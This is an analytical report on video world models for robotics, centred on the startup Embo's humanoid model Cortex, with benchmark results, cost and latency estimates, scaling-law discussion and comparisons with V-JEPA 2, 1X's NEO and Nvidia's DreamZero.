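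The models did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. In another experiment, each scene combined a red ball with four of eight kinds of object, such as jars and bars. Kang and colleagues tested the models on ten combinations missing from the training data. The share of the models' videos that were physically implausible fell from 67% to 10% as the training set grew from 600,000 videos of 6 combinations to 6 million videos of 60. Both the number and the variety of training videos rose, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

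The second result matters more for Embo than the first, because a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen will mostly encounter known kinds of objects in new arrangements, and internet video contains a huge number of these arrangements. The models were also very small by current standards, with at most 456 million parameters. But forces that rarely occur in the data, such as the pull needed to open a badly jammed drawer, may be closer to the case where scale did not help.

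Physics-IQ uses real objects instead of simulated balls. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a set of filmed experiments on solids, fluids, heat, optics and magnetism. In one, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. Each of the 66 experiments was carried out twice and filmed from three angles. The model receives the start of the scene and has to generate the next five seconds. The score compares where, when and how strongly things move in the generated video and in the recording. A score of 100 means that the generated video is as close to the recording as the second take is.

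*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) corrected errors in the benchmark and tested six video models on the new version that spring. The best, Grok Imagine Video, scored 34.8, and the worst, P-Video, scored 25.3. The record on the original benchmark was then 62.6, set by a method that uses a separate world model to guide the video generator.

These scores probably understate what the models have learned about physics. When Rädsch and colleagues improved the text prompts, the original score of OpenAI's Sora 2 rose from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the camera in the generated videos stopped moving. Physics-IQ also scores a video only by how closely it resembles one recording, so the video loses points if the duck falls left instead of right, even if both are possible.

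The published version of the original paper, *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (2026), raises the more basic objection that a model trained only on passive video can hardly tell causes from coincidences, because it never observes what its own intervention would have changed. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats whether passive video is enough as an open question. Embo partly addresses the objection, because its fleet will record what happens when a robot acts.

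### Contact and hidden objects

*WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant recent test. It gave 13 video models 300 robot tasks, each with a first image and an instruction, and scored the clips on six kinds of physical error and on whether they followed the instruction. Every model's two lowest scores were for whether contact causes movement and whether objects fall, rest and collide properly. The three best models passed these checks in 83% to 86% of clips, compared with about 58% for Nvidia's Cosmos 3.

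Typical errors in predicted video include an object that rises while the gripper closes on empty air, or one that hovers after the robot lets go. When a policy trains on these predictions, a reward model that scores only the object's final position would count the first error as a success, and the policy would learn to exploit this kind of mistake.

An automated judge gave the scores, and on a test set it agreed with human raters on only 70% of contact ratings and 66% of support and motion ratings. A biased judge could make all 13 models look weak on the same points, but other teams have found the same weakness in other ways. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that its world model fails mainly when the robot touches objects, and *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) found problems with precise contact and soft objects when it turned generated videos into robot movements.

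Two of Chu and colleagues' comparisons favour humanoids. Of the 13 models, 12 scored higher on robots with hands than on robots with grippers, perhaps because ordinary video contains so many hands. Several of the best models also did much better with a camera on the head than on the wrist. However, the models could generate any movement for each task. When a model is used to train a policy, it has to predict the result of the specific movement the policy produces, even a clumsy one.

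Object permanence means things still exist when they are out of sight. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a 300-question test of permanence and solidity and collected human ratings of 14 video models. They also produced 1.5 million computer-generated training examples, and the model they fine-tuned on these led its category. This suggests that targeted data can reduce video models' weakness in these areas, at least in rendered scenes. Such data would not help a robot whose model has run out of memory, as Dreamer 4 did after about ten seconds.

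### Ranking policies inside a video model

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team tested whether a video model could replace some real trials. The team fine-tuned its video generator, Veo 2, on robot recordings to predict the views from four cameras based on the poses a policy commanded. Eight policies then controlled a simulated two-armed robot for eight seconds at a time, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People watched the videos and marked each attempt a success or failure. The team compared these results with results from real robots. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

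The model ranked the policies accurately, although its predicted success rates were too low. The team also tested it with a changed background, added soft toys and requests for an unfamiliar object. It correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would hurt performance most and the toys least. The videos showed why the unfamiliar object was a problem, as a policy told to pick up a pink brush reached instead for a banana from its training data. The model still had difficulty predicting contact with small objects, and in one video an object that had not been in the scene appeared beside the gripper.

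Other models predict the success rates themselves quite well. *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight policies from 300 starting states in both a physics simulator and its world model. The world model ranked all eight in the same order as the simulator, and its success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average and 7 at most. These results show agreement with a simulator, not with a real robot.

World models can rank robot policies incorrectly when they are run fast. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared three policies inside several world models. With only two denoising steps per prediction, some of the models reversed the real order of two policies. Models trained to have more predictable latent states kept the right order. Training a robot inside a world model requires fast predictions, so a developer has to check the model at the speed it will use for training.

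A correct ranking is only limited evidence that a policy can learn by practising inside the model, because the policies in these tests had never practised there. Reinforcement learning produces policies that reach new states or exploit the model's errors, and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may evaluate such policies incorrectly.

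A world model can also rank policies correctly while mispredicting how they fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared how policies fail in seven world models with how they fail in simulators and on a G1 humanoid. For example, a real policy might grasp a cloth and drop it, while the predicted one reaches for the basket instead. These failures call for different corrections. In tests with simulated two-armed robots, the predicted frequencies of such failure types were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Even the model that best tracked success rates did poorly at predicting the stage at which each policy would fail.

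The same study looked for small changes that made a policy start failing, such as moving the basket. For the two-armed robots, the models understated the change in the success rate in 95.2% of these cases. This result suggests that the varied imagined scenes Embo wants to practise in may be less demanding than they look.

### Training on failures

If world models predict success too often because their training data contains too few failures, the obvious fix is to add more failures. This fix has the strongest experimental support, at least for improving predictions.

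In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful demonstrations to try to make them fail. They loosened the grip, released the object early or tilted the wrist, each to varying degrees. They ran the altered movements to see which failed, then fine-tuned a world model on the results. The table compares one such model with one fine-tuned for equally long on ordinary data, using 484 failed and 1,196 successful attempts in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

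| Measure | Ordinary data | With spoiled demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Failing attempts predicted to succeed | 80% | 30% |
| Successful attempts predicted to fail | 31% | 38% |
| Chance that a success gets a higher score than a failure | 50% | 74% |
| Task success of the simulated robot | 96.4% | 94.8% |

The model trained on ordinary data scored 50% at telling success from failure, no better than guessing. The repaired model could tell them apart, but it predicted failure somewhat too often. Three more training runs gave weaker results, and on average 38% of failures were still predicted as successes. The improvement did not carry over to a group of longer tasks, and the robot's own performance did not improve.

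In tests with a real robot arm moving a cup, the model fine-tuned only on successes predicted an ending that looked like success for 27 of 30 failing attempts. Fine-tuning with spoiled demonstrations reduced that number to 10 in one training run and 12 in another.

The kind of failure mattered. With equal amounts of data, spoiled demonstrations separated the predicted values of success and failure by 0.124, while failures from a policy's ordinary attempts separated them by only 0.014. Spoiled demonstrations show two actions from the same starting point with different results, and this contrast is necessary for a model to learn that the action made the difference. Embo's fleet would therefore produce more useful data by deliberately repeating tasks badly than by only recording accidental failures, though some of those bad attempts could be expensive with a humanoid.

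Two other studies had similar results. In *DreamTrue* (2026), training on contrasting actions cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points on simulated two-armed tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a world model that was trained on failures as well as successes and tested on 540 recorded attempts by six policies on real robots. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But the model received the actions each policy had taken on the real robot, so the policies never had to react to its predictions, as they would in imagined practice.

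### Checks on real robots

The remaining option is to test the policy on a real robot, which catches errors whatever their cause. Retraining on real experience has already helped DayDreamer's robots and, in Minecraft, Dreamer 4.

To tell a robot policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time, a company needs about 350 independent trials of each (for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). Testing ten versions of a policy would therefore take 3,500 trials of a single task. If a video model ranks policies well, the company could use it to discard the weakest versions and test only two or three on robots. But if the policies were trained in that same model, it will overrate the ones that exploit its errors. The company would then need a second model for the ranking, preferably one trained on different data, and real trials for the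 remaining versions.

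## Cortex, Embo's first robot model

Around 30 November 2026, a week after announcing its seed round, Embo published the first results from its own robots. They come from Cortex, a model that controls humanoids doing household chores. Embo reports that Cortex has more than 40 skills and can perform them in sequences lasting about a minute. It succeeds 93% of the time when putting a bowl into a dishwasher, but 24% of the time when taking one out.

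Cortex is a transformer with 35 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as Dreamer 4's world model. Embo pretrained it from scratch on internet video and other data, then post-trained it on data from its humanoids. The company presents it as the world's largest model for humanoids. Among robot models in general, Amazon has a larger one, with 62 billion parameters, running on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

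A model of this size is well within Embo's means. Suppose the pretraining video were as long as HumanNet, a million hours, and that the model took in ten frames a second at 256 tokens each. That makes 9.2 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

6 × 35 billion × 9.2 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations

If one H100 GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run takes about 1.34 million GPU-hours, or $3.4 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The token count is a guess, and failed experiments before the final run would cost extra. Still, Embo could have trained Cortex with a small part of the $110 million.

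### Thirty actions a second

Cortex runs in the cloud and produces actions 30 times a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds for each step. For every action to respond to the newest camera image, the robot has to capture and compress the images, send them to a data centre, wait for the model and receive the command within that time. If the cameras take 8 milliseconds and the network takes 10 for the round trip, the model has 15 left.

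This is difficult with 35 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights occupy 70 GB, which nearly fills the 80 GB of memory on an H100. The chip reads about 3.35 terabytes a second from that memory, so reading the weights once takes 21 milliseconds. Processing the 256 tokens of one frame requires about 18 trillion operations (2 × 35 billion × 256), which take 45 milliseconds at the speed assumed above.

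The usual solution is to split the model across several GPUs. With eight, the arithmetic would ideally take under 6 milliseconds, though exchanging results between them adds some time. Eight GPUs would cost $20 an hour at the same assumed price. A laboratory could afford that, but it would be a serious expense for a robot that tidies kitchens, unless several robots can share the hardware. Storing the weights at one byte each would halve the memory they need.

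Developers can also overlap the steps, so that the robot sends a new image every 33 milliseconds while the data centre is still working on earlier ones. The robot then receives 30 actions a second even if each takes 100 milliseconds to arrive, but every action responds to an image that is 100 milliseconds old. A hand moving at half a metre a second travels 5 cm in that time, enough to miss the rim of a bowl.

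Many robot models hide part of the delay by predicting a short series of actions, called a chunk, which the robot carries out while the model computes the next one. The next chunk then has to fit what the robot did in the meantime. According to *Introducing KinetIQ*, the robot company Humanoid handles this in its KinetIQ system by giving the model the part of the previous chunk that the robot is expected to carry out during the computation. Chunks work well unless something unexpected happens, such as a bowl slipping, which makes the rest of the chunk wrong.

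### System 0

Embo gave balance to a separate controller, "System 0", because a humanoid that starts to tip over cannot wait for a response from a data centre. The name comes from a common way of dividing up robot control, which *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes. System 2, a vision-language model, interprets the scene and the instruction. System 1, a vision-language-action model, turns that interpretation into movement commands, and System 0 coordinates the joints to carry them out.

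Nvidia's *GR00T N1* (2025), a well-known humanoid model, has separate modules for System 2 and System 1. Cortex does both jobs in one transformer. Huh and colleagues left out System 1. Their System 2 was OpenAI's GPT Astra, a general model that chose from a library of ready-made skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. With this setup, a Unitree G1 humanoid cleared up cartons and fetched medicine in a kitchen it had not seen before.

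System 0 can be very small. *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, from Agility Robotics, describes a balance controller for the company's humanoid, Digit, that has fewer than a million parameters. Cortex is at least 35,000 times larger. Agility compares its controller to the brain's motor cortex, whereas Embo uses the name Cortex for the large model above System 0.

Agility and Humanoid both train this layer in physics simulators, where a robot can fall millions of times without damage. If Embo did the same, its robots did not learn to balance from internet video. Embo promised "one unified model" in its launch announcement, and the separate controller makes Cortex a little less unified than that. The compromise is sensible because a robot can learn little from video about the torque in its ankles.

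It does make failures harder to interpret. When the robot drops a bowl, Cortex may have specified the wrong hand position, or System 0 may have failed to reach the right one. Better video prediction would help only with the first problem.

### Did Cortex practise in imagination?

Embo has not said whether Cortex learned through imagined practice. It says Cortex was pretrained on video and other data, then "post-trained" on data from the humanoids. In the earlier announcement, Embo used that term for reinforcement learning, which was to follow fine-tuning on the fleet's recordings, but for Cortex it uses the term for the stage with the robot data. That stage could consist entirely of copying demonstrations, or it could include reinforcement learning, either on real robots or inside the model.

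Cortex seems to have been through the first two stages of Embo's plan, with imagined practice still to come. If Embo had made imagined practice work on a humanoid, it would have every reason to advertise it, since the company based its pitch on the idea and Hafner has worked on it for years.

Imagined practice matters a great deal to the investment case. Without it, Embo pretrains on video and then collects robot data, much as several better-funded competitors do, and each new skill takes hours on real machines. Practice inside the model is supposed to replace many of those hours with computing. Cortex's results can't yet count as evidence for this part of the plan, which is the most distinctive.

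The published results are weak evidence even for video pretraining, because they do not separate its contribution from that of the robot data. Training a second model of the same size on the robot data alone and comparing the two would test this. The Dreamer 4 paper includes this kind of comparison in Minecraft, where video prediction accounted for most of the improvement on the easier items.

The phrase "other data" is also new. It could refer to robot demonstrations, which the Chinese journalist 刘 says Embo uses in pretraining along with video.

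Taking a bowl out of the dishwasher would be a good first test of imagined practice. Embo could let Cortex practise the skill inside the model, without any new recordings, and measure its success rate before and after. If the rate rose from 24% to 50%, with 100 trials each time, the improvement would be far too large to put down to chance.

### From one bowl to a whole chore

Embo deserves credit for publishing the 24%, since many robot companies show only a video of a successful attempt. The gap between the two bowl figures probably comes from how the robot makes contact in each task. When the robot puts a bowl in, the prongs of the rack help guide it, and a centimetre either way may not matter. To take one out, the robot has to fit its fingers between neighbouring dishes, close them on a thin rim and pull without catching on anything.

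*The Curse of Precision* (2026) gives an idea of how expensive small tolerances can be. On three manipulation tasks, including fitting a peg into a hole, the amount of data needed to reach a given success rate followed this rule:

log N = a + b ÷ (P − c)

N is the amount of data, P is the tolerance the task allows, and a, b and c are constants fitted to each task. As P shrinks towards c, the amount of data required rises steeply. If c is 1 mm and going from a tolerance of 5 mm to 3 mm takes ten times as much data, going from 3 mm to 2 mm takes a hundred times as much again. If taking out a bowl allows much less error than putting one in, a few more recordings won't make the robot equally good at both.

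For a household, what counts is the whole chore. If a chore has five steps, each succeeds 93% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is:

0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70

If one of the five is a step like taking out the bowl, the chance drops to:

0.93⁴ × 0.24 ≈ 0.18

The robot might notice the failure and try again. With three tries, the weak step succeeds at least once with a probability of:

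1 − 0.76³ ≈ 0.56

The five-step chore then succeeds 42% of the time. Retrying more than doubles the success rate without improving the skill itself, though the robot has to recognise its failures and not break the bowl when it fails. A 95% success rate for the chore would require about 99% at each step.

Failures add up over longer chores. At a 93% success rate per bowl, the robot would put ten bowls into the machine without a mistake 48% of the time. At a 24% success rate, unloading ten would take about 42 attempts on average, even if no failed attempt moved a bowl out of reach.

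Assuming independence can make the estimated success rate too high or too low. For example, 30% of bowls might be placed so that the robot removes them 80% of the time, while the other 70% are wedged in so that it always fails. The average is still 24%, but three tries raise it only to 30%, because retrying doesn't help with a wedged bowl. In a chore with five different steps, the failures might all come from a few bad days with poor lighting. The steps would then mostly succeed or fail together, and the chore would succeed more than 70% of the time.

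Embo's announcement leaves out success rates for whole chores, which the company needs to publish. A video of a minute-long sequence shows that the robot can complete it, but not how many attempts it needed.

Embo also reports that Cortex recovers from disturbances that were not in its training. This is the most promising of the qualitative results, because small mishaps are the usual cause of failure in policies that copy demonstrations. Part of the recovery may come from the fast control loop. If somebody moves the bowl 10 cm, the next image shows it in a new place, and a policy that can grasp bowls in many places will reach for it there. Coping with a bowl that somebody has turned upside down or filled with water would take more understanding. A list of the disturbances, with a success rate for each, would show which kind of recovery Cortex has learned.

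### The missing trial counts

The announcement doesn't give the number of trials behind its percentages. A rounded 93% could come from as few as 14 trials, with 13 successes. The table shows how much the number of trials matters. The second column is the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method), roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result. The third applies both ends of that range to a chore with five independent steps.

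| Result | True success rate of one step | Success rate of five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 14 | 69% to 99% | 16% to 95% |
| 28 of 30 | 79% to 98% | 31% to 90% |
| 93 of 100 | 86% to 97% | 47% to 86% |
| 930 of 1,000 | 91% to 94% | 62% to 73% |

With 30 trials, which would be fairly normal for a robotics paper, the robot might finish the chore nine times out of ten or fail more than two times out of three. The gap between putting the bowl in and taking it out is so wide that even small samples would probably confirm it, but the exact figures are less reliable.

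Embo has published separate success rates for two of its more than 40 skills, and it may have picked those two because they scored well. If it tested 40 skills 30 times each, and each had a true success rate of 85%, several would score 93% or more by luck. A full list of skills with their success rates would remove this doubt.

The biggest limitation is that Embo tested Cortex in its own environment, and more trials in the same room would not fix that. The humanoids that supplied the robot data presumably worked there too, so the training data may include the same counter, lighting and dishwasher. Embo says it next aims to cover a wider variety of scenes. It has not yet publicly tested its central promise, that robots will work in unfamiliar places without further training.

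Testing that promise requires many kitchens. A thousand attempts in one kitchen are very weak evidence about the next one, because they all share whatever makes that kitchen easy or hard. Even if the robot succeeded on its first attempt in all ten of ten new kitchens, its true success rate across kitchens could be as low as 74%, since a robot with that rate would succeed in all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

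### What the scaling curve predicts

Embo's most important claim for investors may be that Cortex's average success follows a power law over a 400-fold range of compute. This means that each doubling of compute multiplies average success by the same factor. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, the results form a straight line, which a company can extend to estimate how well a larger model will perform before paying to train it. Language model developers have planned their training runs this way for years.

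For robots, it matters greatly whether the power law applies to the success rate or the failure rate. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a power law in success must eventually break down, while one in the failure rate can continue indefinitely. In a hypothetical example where success rises from 20% to 60% over the 400-fold range, both laws fit the two endpoints but predict different success rates beyond them.

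| Further increase in compute | Success, if the failure rate follows a power law | Success, if the success rate follows one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 66% | 77% |
| 16 times | 71% | 100% |
| 400 times | 80% | 180%, which is impossible |

The failure rate is the more natural choice. In *The Curse of Precision*, it fell as a power law in the amount of data on all three tasks. If Cortex behaves the same way, progress will be steady but expensive. In this example, ten times more compute would raise success from 60% to 69%. If the largest run so far cost the $3.4 million estimated above, a run ten times larger would cost $34 million, most of the $50 million for computing in the invented two-year budget.

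Some failures may also have causes that no amount of compute removes, such as a gripper too thick for the gap between two plates. Scaling formulas include these as a constant, E:

L(C) = E + A × C^α

Here C is compute, L is error, and α is negative, so the second term shrinks as C grows. If the error floor E were 20% in the example above, another 400-fold increase in compute would bring success to 73% instead of 80%, and no increase would take it past 80%. Within the range a company has measured, curves with and without a floor can look nearly the same.

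*RoboJEPA* (2026) tested how well formulas of this kind extrapolate for robot world models. Its researchers trained models of several sizes, recorded the lowest prediction error at each compute budget, and used these results to predict runs they had held back. The relationship was regular enough to be useful, but a plain power law's errors were two to three times as large as those of a version whose exponent changes gradually with compute. The best model size also depended on the budget, so a developer who adds compute without enlarging the model will get a higher prediction error than the formula predicts.

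*RoboJEPA* measured how well a model predicts what happens next, but a robot company cares about finished tasks. *EgoScale* (2026) links prediction to robot performance. It pretrained a policy on increasing amounts of first-person human video, and the error in predicting human hand movements fell by a constant amount each time the data doubled, with an almost perfect fit (R² = 0.998). That error also predicted how well a real robot performed after post-training. This is good news for Embo because it suggests that human video helps real robots and that developers can estimate the benefit without testing every model on hardware.

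These curves don't predict how Cortex will perform elsewhere, because a scaling law describes an average over a particular set of tests, and Cortex's tests come from Embo's own environment. The average can also rise smoothly while one skill stays at 24%. *Teach and Grow* (2026), a review of robot scaling studies, notes that new environments and objects often improved a policy more than further recordings of the same conditions. If this holds for Cortex, the wider variety of scenes Embo is aiming for next could help its robots more than another large increase in compute.

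### Humanoid-GPT and the scaling of movement

About six months before Cortex, another team published *Humanoid-GPT* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed scaling study for humanoids on a narrower problem. The study scaled up motion tracking, a System 0 task in which a robot copies a person's movements without falling. Most of the team came from the Chinese robot company Galbot and from universities in Beijing and Shanghai.

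They collected recordings of human movement and converted them to the 29 joints of a Unitree G1. The result was 2 billion frames, over 200 times as many as most earlier trackers used. That is about 11,000 hours at 50 frames a second, but roughly four-fifths of it consists of speeded-up or slowed-down copies. Training then took two steps:

1. The researchers sorted the movements into groups with similar rhythms and trained a separate expert policy for each of about 384 groups, by reinforcement learning in a physics simulator.
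2. They trained one transformer to imitate all the experts. The transformer controlled the simulated robot, and at every moment the relevant expert supplied the action it would have taken. The transformer could therefore learn how to recover from its own mistakes, which recordings of perfect movements cannot teach.

In the table, success is the share of unfamiliar movements that the simulated robot followed without falling. Position error is the average distance between points on its body and where they should have been.

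| Training frames | Parameters | Success | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5.7 million | 83.3% | 63 mm |
| 20 million | 5.7 million | 86.0% | 46 mm |
| 200 million | 22.1 million | 88.3% | 45 mm |
| 2 billion | 22.1 million | 90.4% | 41 mm |
| 2 billion | 80.4 million | 92.6% | 41 mm |

Failures fell from 16.7% in the first row to 7.4% in the last, which used 1,000 times as much data and a model 14 times as large. Giving the same model ten times as much data cut failures by 16% in one case and 18% in the other. Making the model 3.6 times larger cut them by 22%, so at the top of the range, increasing model size helped more than adding data. Qi and colleagues found that the medium-sized model's gains slowed slightly after 200 million frames. Varied data also helped, because common movements such as walking otherwise crowded out rare ones.

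The researchers also tested the small and medium models on a real G1, which danced to four songs with movements that weren't in the training data. With the medium model, the robot's joints were off by about 5 to 6 degrees on average, compared with 4.4 degrees in the simulator. The medium model was more accurate than three earlier trackers on every dance.

All this took about 15,000 GPU-hours, around a hundredth of the estimate for Cortex's pretraining. Training for balance and movement is easy to scale because a simulator provides unlimited practice and a program can score every attempt by comparing two poses. Nobody has an equally reliable simulator or score for taking a bowl out of a dishwasher, and Embo hopes a learned world model will fill that gap.

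Humanoid-GPT has no camera and no information about objects such as bowls. Qi and colleagues removed recordings in which people interacted with objects, such as sitting on chairs. Its average position error of 41 mm may also help explain why chores remain hard for a robot that moves well. That average is for whole-body movements, many of them fast, so a slow reach should be more accurate. But a hand that is 4 cm off will miss the rim of a bowl, so a model like Cortex has to use the cameras to track the hand and keep correcting its position, up to 30 times a second.

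## World models from other teams on real robots

Embo has not said how much internet video contributed to Cortex, but other teams have published fuller accounts of robots that rely on video prediction. Meta, the humanoid maker 1X and Nvidia each turn predictions into movements differently, and none of their systems uses imagined practice. A few research groups tried it on real robots in 2026. In the best result, a robot arm's average success rate rose from 43% to 75%.

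### V-JEPA 2: planning by search

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's model in two stages. In the first stage, an encoder with a billion parameters learned from more than a million hours of internet video without action labels. The training program hid patches of each clip, and a second network predicted the latent state of those patches instead of their pixels. This lets the model ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. LeCun, whose startup AMI Labs also builds models that predict latent states, was one of the researchers.

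The team then froze the encoder and trained a network with 300 million parameters to predict the effects of actions. The training data for this step was just under 62 hours of recordings of a Franka robot arm, taken from the DROID dataset, so the model trained on over 16,000 hours of internet video for every hour of robot data. Each action was seven numbers describing the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening over a quarter of a second. The recordings included failures, and the team used no rewards or task descriptions.

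To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the goal, such as the gripper holding a cup. The program then scores each possible action by how far its predicted result is from that photograph:

distance = sum of |predicted latent state − latent state of the goal image|

The real latent state has about 360,000 numbers, but suppose it had only three and the goal was (0.9, 0.2, 0.5). If the model predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.4) for moving left, the distance to the goal is 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.3. If it predicts (0.3, 0.6, 0.5) for moving right, the distance is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.0, so the robot moves left.

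The search works like PlaNet's but looks only one action ahead. It tests 800 candidate actions in each of ten rounds. The arm then makes the chosen movement, which is at most 13 cm, and the search starts again from a new camera image.

Assran and colleagues tested the model in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, and collected no training data there. The table shows success rates over 20 trials per task, ten in each laboratory. Octo is a VLA that the team fine-tuned on DROID.

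| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the empty gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) calls V-JEPA 2 the strongest case for learning from video without action labels. The result is impressive because the arm worked in unfamiliar rooms after training on so little robot data. However, V-JEPA 2 and Octo differ in their whole method as well as their training data, so comparing them doesn't show how much of V-JEPA 2's advantage came from internet video.

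Grasping was the hardest part. The arm usually picked up the cup by putting one finger inside and gripping the rim, so a slightly inaccurate movement missed it. To grasp the box, the arm had to open its fingers wide enough. Strangely, it did better at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, though picking up the box requires grasping it. The set-ups may have differed, and 20 trials give only rough figures.

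The robot also had help that a household robot would lack. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied photographs of two intermediate stages and the finished result, and the program switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. Without the intermediate photographs, the search would have to look much further ahead, where prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. The robot's base was often out of view, which made it hard for the model to infer which way a command would move the arm.

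### Inferring the action between two frames

1X and Nvidia avoid this search. Their models predict a video of the task going well, then infer the movements that would produce it. This second step requires an inverse dynamics model, which NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes as starting from a current and a future observation. In the notation for world models, it swaps the action and the next state:

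world model: p(s′ | s, a)

inverse dynamics model: p(a | s, s′)

Suppose a camera above a table shows a gripper at pixel 200 in one frame and at pixel 230 a tenth of a second later. If one pixel corresponds to 1 mm at that distance, the gripper moved 3 cm to the right, and the model outputs the command for that movement. If the gripper were twice as far from the camera, one pixel would correspond to about 2 mm and the same shift would mean 6 cm, so the model has to estimate depth correctly. Like any model that works from images alone, it also can't measure force.

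An inverse dynamics model can learn from any recording of the robot moving, even if the movements serve no purpose. It only has to learn how this robot's commands change what the camera shows, while the video model supplies the knowledge of how to do the task. But the robot will also copy mistakes in the predicted video, such as reaching for the wrong object.

### 1X: generating a video of the task

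1X (2026) applied this method to its humanoid, NEO. The company started with a 14-billion-parameter video generator already trained on web video. It then trained the model on 900 hours of first-person video of people handling objects, followed by 70 hours of recordings from NEO, nearly all of which show the robot picking things up or putting them down.

The 70 hours do not include the data for the inverse dynamics model. 1X trained that model on 400 hours of NEO recordings, including random movements, so the whole system may have used as much as 470 hours of robot data. That is still far less than the tens of thousands of hours used to train popular VLAs.

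NEO carries out an instruction in four steps:

1. The program takes an image from NEO's camera and an instruction such as "pull tissue".
2. The video model generates five seconds of video in which NEO does the task.
3. The inverse dynamics model compares frames that are eight apart and infers the movements between them. The program averages several estimates to make the movements smoother.
4. NEO carries out the movements.

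NEO does not replan during those five seconds. If the tissue box slides away, the hand continues to where the box was in the generated video.

1X tested NEO on eight tasks, with 30 trials of each. NEO had some success at grabbing a bag of chips, opening a sliding door, steaming a shirt, ironing, using a watering can and scrubbing a dish. It failed every trial of pouring cereal and drawing a smiley face, so its true success rate on each is probably below 10%. A 1X researcher said in a press release that users can "turn any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action", which may be true in the sense that NEO will attempt any task, including some at which it almost always fails.

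The generated videos tend to be too optimistic. 1X reports that the robot's hand sometimes reaches an object in the video but stops short or goes too far in reality. The company blames the video model's weak depth perception, a result of learning from single-camera footage.

Generating more videos helped a little. NEO pulled a tissue from a box 30% of the time with one generated video, and 45% when the team generated eight and chose the best. 1X does not give the number of trials for this comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is chance. The 45% is also far below what luck in generating the video would predict. If each video independently had a 30% chance of working and the team could always recognise one that would, the success rate would be:

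1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94%

So either the good videos were hard to recognise or, more likely, all eight often had the same mistake, such as a wrong distance to the box.

1X also tested versions of the model without the 900 hours of human video. Leaving it out made little difference to grabbing chips, a task that resembled NEO's own training data. But only the version with both human video and detailed captions succeeded in scrubbing a dish. The tests were not blind, and one task is weak evidence, but the results are encouraging for Embo, which needs video most for tasks its robots haven't practised.

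### DreamZero: predicting video and actions together

Nvidia has published two relevant systems in 2026, DreamZero and Cosmos 3. DreamZero has the better evidence from real robots. Like the previous system, it started as a 14-billion-parameter video generator (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*). The team trained it on about 500 hours of teleoperation with the AgiBot G1, a mobile robot with two arms. The recordings came from 22 places, including homes, supermarkets and offices. On average, a recording lasted a little over four minutes and contained about 42 small tasks.

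DreamZero has no separate inverse dynamics model. One network removes noise from future frames and future actions together, which amounts to learning both parts of this product:

p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(actions | past, video)

The first factor is video prediction, and the second is inverse dynamics. Each prediction covers 1.6 seconds and contains 48 actions. Afterwards, the program replaces the predicted frames in the model's memory with real camera images, so errors in the video don't accumulate from one prediction to the next. Imagined practice has no real images to substitute, so it needs a world model that stays accurate for longer.

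Ye and colleagues tested the robots with unfamiliar objects, in a different geographic area from where they had collected the data. Their main measure was task progress, which gives partial credit for an unfinished task. The last column shows the best VLA in each test.

| Test | Trials per model | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, 10 familiar tasks | 80 | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, 10 unfamiliar tasks | 80 | 39.5% | 16.3% |
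| Franka arm, 20 unfamiliar tasks | 40 | 49% | 33% |

The AgiBot figures are strong evidence that video prediction helps a robot in new places, especially because the VLAs had first trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. On unfamiliar tasks, DreamZero averaged 85.7% progress at taking a hat off a mannequin and 59.2% at shaking hands.

All the models look better when scored on task progress than on completed tasks, though. The team trained a separate version of DreamZero on DROID for the Franka arm, and it completed only 22.5% of the unfamiliar tasks, compared with 12.5% for the best VLA. With 40 trials each, that is nine successes against five, a difference that could be chance.

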